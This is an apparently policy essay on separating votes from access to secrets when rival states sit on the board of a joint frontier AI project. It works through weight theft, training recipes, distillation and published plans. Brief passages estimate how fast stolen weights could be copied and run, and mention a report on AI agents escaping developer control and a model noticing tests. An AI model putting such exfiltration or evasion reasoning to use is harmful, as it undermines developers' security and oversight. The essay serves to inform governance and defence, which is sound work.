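# Board seats for rival states and the protection of secrets in a joint AI project

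## Why owning part of an AI project need not mean seeing its secrets

A joint AI project would be a frontier AI developer that several states own and govern together. Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and today they are a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. The governments in a joint project would contribute money or computing power and send representatives to a board, which would decide matters such as whether to train a larger model, when to release it and who may use it. Most of the computers and staff would probably be in one country, the host state.

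No project of this kind exists, but the idea has been around for a few years in AI policy and much longer in nuclear policy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines an international partnership that would develop and distribute advanced AI. It lists as one of the partnership's forerunners the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed after the Second World War to hold dangerous nuclear technology in common.

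Some of the owners might be rival members, meaning states that hold a stake in the project and might use its knowledge against the other members. A rival member would expect a say in decisions in return for joining. In ordinary companies, having a say does not give an owner access to everything the company knows. A joint project could separate the two in the same way, though it would be harder.

### Why a rival might get a seat at all

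Proposals for an international AI project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. So a state that could build a frontier system alone would have to stop its own frontier development.

A rival state might agree to stop building its own frontier AI partly because it fears the technology. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But even if a state accepts this argument, stopping means losing the income from its own systems, their military and scientific uses, and its influence over what anyone builds next. If the deal later collapses, the state has to start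 again from behind. A board seat is a way to compensate it for these losses. Ho and colleagues raised the possibility, which they called speculative, that developing frontier AI collectively could give states a reason to take part in a wider system of rules.

If states are given a place in the project in exchange for promising not to train frontier models themselves, the host will least want to inform the states whose promise is worth the most. A country with its own laboratories, engineers and data centres gives up a great deal by making that promise, but it is also best placed to use whatever it learns on the board. A small country that could never have trained a frontier model gives up very little, and it could do little with the project's secrets if it had them.

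Designers can lower the stakes by giving board seats less power. Forethought's proposal, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would leave daily control with the United States and give other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. This still leaves open what those countries must know to use their influence well.

### Where US-China talks stand

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to such a project, have got as far as discussing guardrails on AI. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump told reporters that he and President Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). When asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a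 protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*.

By September Trump had changed his position. On the 24th, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, he said that China and the United States both wanted to leave AI where it was, and that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). A day later the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, along with a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming both in nearly the same words, though the Chinese text kept the term "AI".

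Neither government has said much about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, the plans had grown to include sharing good practice in testing advanced models. The public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

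Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for the technology (NPR, cited in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Bessent gave some details in an interview, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

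The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention joint guardrails. Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

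The public statements from these talks contain nothing about common ownership, joint development or either country looking inside the other's systems, so it would be a mistake to read the talks as first steps towards a joint project. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that even a formal agreement might be "near impossible" (*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, ABC News, 2026). Still, the incident channel already poses a small version of the problem that a joint board would face. A useful warning has to describe what went wrong with a model,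 and that description may reveal something about how the model works.

### A share, a vote and a look inside

The phrase "a seat at the table" combines three rights that the founders of a joint project could grant separately: a share of the returns (in money or in use of the finished system), a vote, and access to information.

If an investor buys a fifth of the shares in a company that makes a soft drink from a secret formula, the investor receives a fifth of any dividends and casts a fifth of the votes at the annual meeting, for instance on who should sit on the board. The investor can also read the annual accounts and may be able to obtain some other papers, but the shares give no right to see any of the formula.

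Company law mostly allows people to own part of a company without seeing its secrets. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder who wants to inspect the books must have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, and can then see only papers that serve that purpose. Many private British companies adopt standard rules under which nobody may inspect the records merely because they own shares, unless the law, the directors or a shareholders' vote allows it.

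Rights to profits, votes and information can also be held separately in other combinations. Some companies issue shares that pay dividends but carry no vote. Some governments have kept a "golden share" in a privatised firm, which lets them block a takeover but pays them nothing. An auditor can see most of a company's financial records without owning shares or having a vote.

Directors are entitled to see more than shareholders because they have to supervise the business, which they can hardly do from the annual accounts. A Delaware director may examine the company's books for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and British law lets directors inspect a company's accounting records at all times. If a joint project copied these rules, a state would see little if it held only shares, but could ask for a lot through a representative on the board.

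But companies can be open with their directors because directors owe them loyalty. A director who gave the soft-drink formula to a competitor would break that duty, and the company could sue. A government's representative on a joint board would owe loyalty to that government and would routinely report home. If the project's secrets then turned up in a national laboratory, it is hard to see which court could provide a remedy. Even ordinary companies can keep some information from directors. Delaware judges have accepted that a board may withhold its legal advice from a director whose interests have come into open conflict with the company's.

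The company comparison shows that owning and voting do not by themselves require access to secrets. It gives much less support to keeping secrets from board members. A joint project that wanted to do that would have to write the limits into its founding agreement.

### Too little and too much

Suppose the founders do write such limits, and a rival member accepts a fifth of the votes and no access. The board must decide whether to release a new model. The project's staff, most of whom live and work in the host state, report that the model has passed its safety tests. The member must vote without any grounds for believing or disbelieving them. The tests may have been easy. The host's intelligence services may be running a stronger model that the board has never heard of, or the version that the member's own ministries use may contain a hidden flaw. The member also cannot tell whether it is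 getting its share of the returns, because it cannot see how much computing the project uses, or for whom.

The member's position would also get worse with time. In the first year, it would still have researchers who had recently built large models and could spot an implausible claim. But because it has promised to stop that work, its best people would move to other jobs, and what the rest knew would go out of date. A government that foresaw this might well refuse the seat, or accept it and keep a secret programme going as insurance.

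Now suppose that the member sees everything, including the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training recipe (the methods, data choices and settings used to produce them). With enough chips, it could run a copy of the model or use the recipe to try to train another. It could then leave and start its own programme at the point the joint project had reached, after the other members had paid for much of the research. Or it might stay and ask for more at every vote, since everyone on the board would know that it could leave.

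Chip controls reduce this danger but don't remove it. Bessent described the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, as the most advanced that China can buy under licence, and said that China was probably many years behind in building its own. A state in that position would struggle to repeat a large training run, even if it had the recipe. But it could use stolen weights sooner, because running a finished model for a limited number of users takes far less computing than training it did.

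The Associated Press story reports that the United States has already accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and that China has accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly. An American official who believes China is extracting capabilities will want a rival member to see as little as possible, but a Chinese official who believes the United States wants a monopoly will suspect that a seat without access is meant to get China to stop competing.

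The host can share a withheld document later but cannot take back one it has already shared. This is a good argument for starting with narrow access, but it has limits because votes can be irreversible too. A member that approves the release of a dangerous model because nobody showed it the test results cannot undo that vote after seeing them.

The dilemma is worst if access has to be all or nothing. It eases if a member can learn enough to judge a decision without learning enough to build the system, and how far that is possible depends on what knowledge each task requires. Governments and companies already have several ways to give people partial access. In a black box arrangement, a party owns or operates equipment without access to how it works inside. A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it for their task. A clearance tier is a level of access given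 to a person or state after vetting. An observer seat is a place at board meetings without a vote. The agreement determines which board papers the observer receives, so an observer with generous terms may read more of a company's secrets than an investor who owns a fifth of it.

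## Which knowledge gives a state capability and which lets it govern

Capability-conferring knowledge helps its holder build, copy or run a dangerous system. Governance-relevant knowledge is what a member needs in order to vote on a decision, oversee it or object to it. Most items of knowledge in a frontier project belong mainly to one group, but several of the most important belong to both. The founders therefore cannot give directors everything they need to govern without also giving them some capability-conferring knowledge.

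### What a board has to be told

What a director needs to know depends on what the board decides. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out both for a hypothetical project run by the American government alone. Its board would decide whether to approve training new models and expanding what existing systems are allowed to do. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set multiple or a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. An emergency channel would carry urgent warnings.

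The directors in this plan all answer to one government, so the plan barely addresses what to withhold from them. But the plan's list is still useful, and it includes neither the model weights nor the training recipe.

A joint project would also have to tell its directors of the existence of every model it has built. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay on how to measure progress inside frontier companies (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Its charts showed three models that Anthropic had not released, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the essay by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for its best public model. If the directors did not know about such a model, they could spend a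 meeting debating whether to release a system when the staff had already built a better one.

### Model weights

A thief who takes the weights does not need to understand how the project produced them. If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each one takes up one byte, the file is about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes.

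This assumes that the thief already has a way in, can read the file, and can use the line's full capacity. Getting in is the hard part. A project can also slow the copying. If it limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same file takes more than nine days to transfer, and somebody may notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a portable drive, since a pocket-sized one can hold a terabyte.

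The thief could then run the model on a single ordinary server with eight H200s, the chip that China can buy under licence. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight have just enough to hold the one-terabyte model. An intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory may need only a few copies of the model.

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a report setting out five levels of protection for model weights, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Hastings-Woodhouse summarises the report as finding that a company may be unable to stop such a state without government help. The problem was still unsolved in late 2026. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and focus on weight security and alignment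 research. A joint project could get government help more easily than a company can, but the help would come mostly from the host state, whose security services would be guarding the weights against some of the project's owners.

A director gains almost nothing from holding the weights, because nobody can tell whether a model is safe by reading a trillion numbers. People learn that mainly by running tests on the model, so a director needs the test results and some assurance that the staff tested the same model they plan to release.

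Stolen weights lose their commercial value within months, as better models come out, but they stay dangerous for much longer. A model that can help with an attack today can still help in three years, unless defences have improved.

### The training recipe

The recipe is most valuable to a state that is short of chips, because better methods can substitute for more computing. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's essay, algorithms have advanced so fast over the past few years that they have driven most of the growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But Kaplan adds that computing is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a great deal of it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning (training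 by trial and reward).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much capability gain comes from better methods. It combines the test scores of 179 models into one capability scale and fits the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. It estimates k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

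That figure allows a rough estimate of how much computing capacity a leaked recipe could make up for. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to compare one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a gap of about 14 times. If methods improve sixfold a year, they make up for that gap in about 1.5 years (log(14.3)/log(6)). A state that obtained 1.5 years' worth of methods it had lacked could therefore offset the whole gap in computing.

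This would bring Horinger to roughly where a joint project at Colossus 2 would have stood 1.5 years earlier. Horinger would still be behind because the project would be using the same methods with 14 times the computing power.

The annual rate of improvement is the least certain of the calculation's assumptions. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an older estimate of threefold a year, which would lengthen the 1.5 years to 2.4. Its own estimate for developers who are catching up is 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which would shorten the 1.5 years to between eight months and a year. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that the high figure relies on models whose developers had used a lot of computing to make up for poor methods,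 so almost anyone who caught up with those models would look efficient. The objection seems right for a rival trying to match the best developers, so the lower figures are the better guide here.

The calculation also assumes that a method helps a small site as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that this is often false. In its extrapolation to the frontier, 91% of the efficiency gains came from two innovations: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more as training runs get larger. They have been public for years, so a leak today would reveal other methods, but those may also depend on scale.

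The loss may be modest for a site with a fourteenth of the computing budget. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the saving grows steadily between those sizes, a site with 7% of the larger budget would still save a factor of about 3.

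The 7% figure compares only two sites, but a country has many. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Making up for a gap that size would take 1.8 years of progress in methods. Every version of this calculation also assumes that a state can use methods from a written description, although people learn much of the skill of training large models from others who have done it.

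Newer methods cut the computing needed for a given result sixfold a year, which halves it about every five months. Training recipes may now be going out of date faster than that. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. This loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though the loss alone does not show how much of the change came from methods and how much from bigger training runs.

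Because recipes age, a joint project could release them to members after a delay of, say, two years. But recipes lose value only because somebody keeps inventing better ones. If the board voted to slow down, which is one of the main reasons for having a joint project, the old recipes would stay valuable for longer. The same is true for any member that had given up its own research, since even a two-year-old recipe might be better than anything its engineers had used.

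### Data, training environments and failed experiments

Training data may matter more than model design, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar argument from finished models. Alibaba's Qwen3 greatly outperforms Meta's older Llama 2, although their architectures are practically the same, and the essay attributes this almost entirely to larger and better-chosen data.

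Patel and Han also found that the gains from data and from design hardly depended on each other. If this holds for large models, then even when a project splits its secrets into compartments, a rival that obtained only the dataset could train a model of its own design on it and get most of the data's benefit. It may not hold, because their runs were tiny and they suspect that careful data selection matters less in big models.

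Training environments are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as a programming problem with a set of tests. Developers use them for reinforcement learning, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of them. A rival that copied an environment could use it directly in its own training. A director seldom needs the environments themselves, but does need to know whether the project is deliberately training a model in skills such as breaking into computer networks.

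A rival that knows which ideas failed can skip those experiments. This knowledge is easy to overlook because failed experiments produce no model. A state with few chips would benefit most, since it has the least computing power to waste. Directors do not need a list of failures unless one is relevant to safety.

### Test results, incidents and budgets

A capability score shows how far the project has got without showing how it got there. Frontier companies had long treated their loss curves as among their most sensitive figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's. OpenAI conceded in the announcement that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic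 published its own curve twelve days later. Since two competitors can make these curves public, a joint project can show them to its directors.

Incident reports vary more in how much they would help a rival. A short report can tell a director what happened, who was harmed and whether the staff contained it, and little of that would be useful to a rival. Explaining the cause can reveal more, as American companies discovered when they helped investigate Chinese rocket failures. 机器之心 notes that some recent alignment incidents came from faulty training environments. To explain such a fault properly, an engineer has to describe the environment and how it gave out rewards.

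A rival that knows the project's compute budgets and schedules can time its own moves, but this information goes out of date once a training run ends. Directors need the budgets and schedules to vote on the next run and to check that each member is getting its share. Anthropic already publishes some information of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company divides its computing.

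Two figures that are harmless on their own can reveal more together, though. A director who knows how capable a model is and how much computing it took can work out how efficient the project's methods are. That would not reveal the methods themselves, but it could show a government that it had enough chips to get the same result.

The table compares the eight kinds of knowledge. Its entries on lost value are rough judgements, except for the recipe figure, which follows from the sixfold estimate.

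| Knowledge | What a rival could do with it | How fast it loses value | Does a director need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, strip out its safeguards, train it further | Commercial value in months; danger over years | No |
| Training recipe | Train a comparable model with less computing | Newer methods halve the computing needed about every five months; slower in a pause | Only an outline of methods that affect safety |
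| Data and training environments | Improve its own models, even without the rest of the recipe | Slowly for good data; faster for environments, as models master the tasks | Only the sources of data and any dangerous skills trained |
| Failed experiments | Skip dead ends and save computing | Over a year or two, as the field moves on | Rarely |
| Capability test results | Learn how far the project has got; with the test methods, draw out the same abilities | Scores in months; test methods more slowly | Yes for results, seldom for methods |
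| Safety findings | Fix its own models, or attack the project's | Until the project corrects the fault; general fixes last longer | Yes for the fault and the evidence that a fix works |
| Incident reports | Learn about weaknesses and, from the cause, about training | Quickly once the staff repair the fault | Yes for the event and the harm; only part of the cause |
| Compute budgets and schedules | Time its own moves and estimate efficiency | When the run ends | Yes |

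### What rivals could work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers a similar question about safety research between states that own nothing in common. It considers four dangers: joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose other national security secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

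They then judged four areas of research against these dangers and found two easier for rivals to share. One is verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim about a system, such as how much computing a training run used. The other is protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. These mostly record what everyone already knows. They thought shared infrastructure was harder, because computers and software meant for safety research can also be used to build stronger models. They also considered evaluations, which test what models can do, harder to share.

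These are the judgements of 22 researchers, not experimental results, and Bucknall and colleagues do not tell states to avoid the harder areas. But the ranking is awkward for a joint board, because a director most needs test results, and testing is one of the areas they judged harder for rivals to share.

The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because Bucknall and colleagues are mostly concerned about the methods of testing, and a director can read a model's score without access to those methods. Testers use techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and these can also improve the model in ordinary use. Their example is telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and now appears in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A precise test of a dangerous skill also helps anyone who wants to build that skill measure their progress.

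### A test result that reveals a dangerous ability

Suppose the staff find that a new model can plan an attack on the control systems of a power grid. Before the directors vote on its release, they need to know that the model has this ability, how dangerous it is, and whether the safeguards hold. They do not need the prompts that elicited it, and certainly not the plan itself. If the testers used the host's own grid as the target, the plan would also reveal that grid's weak points.

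So the project can tell the board its conclusion and the score, and keep the prompts and the plan in a small compartment. But a sceptical director must then take the conclusion on trust. A member that suspects the host of exaggerating a danger, perhaps to keep a useful model to itself, will ask for the prompts and the plan, which the host least wants to share.

Even the conclusion may give something away, because a rival with a fairly strong model of its own would learn that the ability exists and might find it within a few weeks of looking. Governments dealt with this problem when AI models found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. The project can delay telling the board in such a case, but if it waits until after the vote, the directors will have approved something without knowing the main argument against it.

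### A fix that also makes models more capable

Some safety methods improve the product. The usual example, which Bucknall and colleagues also give, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Researchers developed the method to make models behave as people want, and it also made them far more useful.

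Kaplan's figures suggest a more troublesome case. Anthropic scored four recent models for misbehaviour in automated tests. According to 机器之心, the misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, so the more capable models behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. If the pattern is real, part of the remedy for bad behaviour is a stronger base model, which nobody could share without sharing the capability.

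Some fixes can be shared without revealing the dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A filter that screens a model's answers might be shareable in the same way because it sits outside the model, but a change to the model's training is much less likely to be.

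The American motive was that a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too. That motive is weaker in a joint project, because its members have promised not to build their own frontier models. A director has to know that a fault existed and that the fix works, but a member with no frontier model has nothing to apply the fix to. If a member still runs older or smaller models at home with the same fault, however, withholding the fix would leave its citizens, and perhaps everyone else, exposed to a danger the project knows how to remove.

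### Copying a model by asking it questions

Through distillation, a developer can copy much of a strong model's ability without stealing or even seeing its weights or recipe. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The copy usually falls short of the original, especially on subjects the questions did not cover, but it costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

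Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier by distilling the best American models, smuggling American chips and renting others abroad, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a technology commentator's newsletter (Parekh, 2026). In November 2026 the American government and American laboratories moved to block all three. The newsletter does not separate the effect of distillation from that of the chips, so it is weak evidence of how much a rival gains from distillation alone.

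Restricting what directors may read does not prevent distillation. A member might accept a board seat with no access to secrets and take its share of the returns as use of the finished model for its ministries, hospitals and companies. Those users would send millions of questions a day, and the member could keep every answer to train its own model. This seemingly harmless use could lose the project much of its lead, even if the founders wrote perfect rules for board papers.

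*Position Paper: Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access by which part of a model people can reach, what they may do with it, and who they are, which is more useful than a simple list of secrets. It also notes that a user may be able to extract information about one part of a model through access to another. On this view, "outputs" is too broad a category for a rule. A doctor who asks the model forty questions a day and a laboratory that asks forty million both have access to its outputs, but only the laboratory can collect enough of them to train a copy.

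The project could cap the number of questions, hide the model's reasoning and show only its answers, or watch for patterns that look like distillation. To watch for those patterns, its staff would have to monitor what the member's government asks. Few governments would send real questions about defence or diplomacy to a system whose logs are stored in a rival's territory. A member might accept monitoring of its schools and hospitals but not of its foreign ministry, and the project would then need to set a low cap on the ministry's unmonitored questions.

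### Evidence that the line sometimes fails

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models, has had to deal with the boundary between knowledge that gives capability and knowledge needed to govern. It sees confidential material inside AI companies and publishes its conclusions, but the companies can remove sensitive details first.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. A reader, including a rival state's director, could follow most of the reasoning.

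METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with a quite different outcome. The broad conclusions about risk appeared freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

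The difference probably comes from the subject matter. An assessor can explain whether a company supervises its AI agents well by describing permissions, logs and alarms, and a competitor learns little from those about how to train a model. But the evidence that AI is speeding up research is largely the research itself. A joint board would need to know about that acceleration when deciding whether to slow down, and a member from a rival state would have to vote on the basis of METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

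## What published plans for a joint AI project let members see

Since 2023 researchers have published at least five detailed plans for developing frontier AI jointly. Between them, the plans cover who would pay, who would vote, where the data centres would be and how the members would divide the profits. None lists the documents that a government on the board could read. Readers have to infer this from lists of benefits and remarks about security, which sometimes don't provide an answer.

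### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest of the published plans to a founding document. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, attached a draft treaty in plain English. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so it would be unfair to read the treaty as a lawyer would, but it does show which rights a careful author thought to include.

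MacAskill proposes the United States and eight allies as founding members. He chose Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information with the United States through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. He added the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. China may join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not agree to that. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

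Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. China could easily exceed 1%, because the founders would leave 23% of the equity for others to buy.

The draft treaty gives members three benefits beyond what other cooperative countries receive: a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips. Members could also pay to use some of the models through an API, an interface that sends questions to a model running on the developer's computers. The listed benefits do not include model weights or research findings. The project would own the intellectual property, including the models.

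A Chinese governor would vote on when to deploy a model and on the principles it should follow, such as a rule against loyalty to any single country. China would care a great deal about that rule. To know whether a finished model followed it, the governor would need test results, and probably Chinese engineers who could test the model themselves. The treaty neither grants nor rules out a right to either.

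The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and it would own the work they did under the treaty. MacAskill also does not say who could see the methods these companies had already spent years developing.

MacAskill's security measures are meant to stop countries outside the project from stealing the weights and to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it had AGI. To prevent an American seizure, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, if technically feasible, and the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. China, as a non-founder, would have neither. MacAskill notes that more participants could make information security harder, but he does not discuss the risk that a member might use at home what its governor has read. His plan leaves unclear whether the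 project would treat China as an owner or as a possible spy.

The treaty is clearer about the project's right to inspect its members. A member that wanted to train its own model with more than 10²⁷ operations would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. An American-led body could therefore examine a Chinese training run, but China would have no stated right to examine the project's runs.

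The 1964 agreements that set up Intelsat gave members "free access to all inventions, technical data and information", according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar. For the European allies, access to the technology was one of the two main benefits, along with a say in running the system. The AGI treaty gives members a say but not this access, and MacAskill does not explain why.

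Intelsat never had to test that clause with a rival state, though. Its first members were the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and the Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971.

The 1964 terms were also temporary, and the members later negotiated permanent ones that reduced American influence. MacAskill copies this feature, and his permanent terms would be due five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. A Chinese government that accepted a narrow seat in the hope of better terms might still be waiting when the project finished building AGI.

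### Two plans for friendly countries

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. The United States and China are not bridge powers, so the members would be countries that worry about depending on either of them.

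This plan is the most open of the five on secrets. It requires any agreement to protect what each member already owns and to provide for sharing what the members develop together, including industrial secrets. A clause that covered only patents would give members very little, because leading laboratories, according to the memo, protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret.

Abecassis and colleagues are more cautious in the rest of the memo, writing that research findings "could be" shared regularly. A country's access could grow with its contribution, and countries could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner, depending partly on national security risks. The founders would decide whether members received the models under licence, through a central service or by open release. A founding member could therefore expect to see at least the jointly developed parts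 of the training recipe. A research partner could not tell what it would get, and Abecassis and colleagues do not say who would decide that a secret was too sensitive to share with one.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in July 2025), Belfield wants the United States to lead a partnership with allied democracies and large Western companies. He describes two ways for allies to use a finished model. They could send it questions through a central API. Or, if security were good enough, the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement a gated release.

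Belfield compares sending the model's weights to licence holders with an enrichment plant shipping fuel to power stations under international inspection. Monitors would check that the licence holders did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model.

Belfield thinks the partners would be unlikely to vote on decisions, and that the American government would probably decide after notifying and consulting its allies. The allies in his plan would therefore get more of the technology than the members in MacAskill's, but have less power over it.

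Members would also learn when the project planned a training run, how long it would last, and what computing and data it would use. Belfield thinks a joint project would have to share this information internally, but he does not say whether members would learn the training methods. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partners received different amounts of technology, but he does not say what each tier would receive in an AI project.

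### Plans that a rival could join

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure laboratory and a ban on advanced training runs everywhere else. Any state could sign up, and the United States and China might champion the scheme together, but signing would not let a state see the research. The proposal seeks broad participation in the ban but limits participation in the most advanced work. Scientists would pass strict background checks, work in separate compartments and promise not to join similar projects afterwards. The laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those from signatory countries.

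Hausenloy and colleagues are unusually explicit that states would have good reasons to join even without access to the internal research. They expect members to influence the direction of AI, but they describe no board and do not explain how a signatory would find out whether the laboratory was keeping its promises.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a company instead of a treaty organisation. Foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares that carry votes and a right to profits, perhaps up to 20% for a single country. The host government could require vetting of technical staff and other measures against espionage. The paper does not say whether a 20% stake would bring a board seat or what such a shareholder could read, but it notes that the American government can already restrict what foreign investors in defence companies learn.

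He also suggests that the company could keep some data centres and even model weights abroad, to make it harder for the United States to seize the whole company. This might put the weights in a rival state, but he does not suggest that the host country could look at them.

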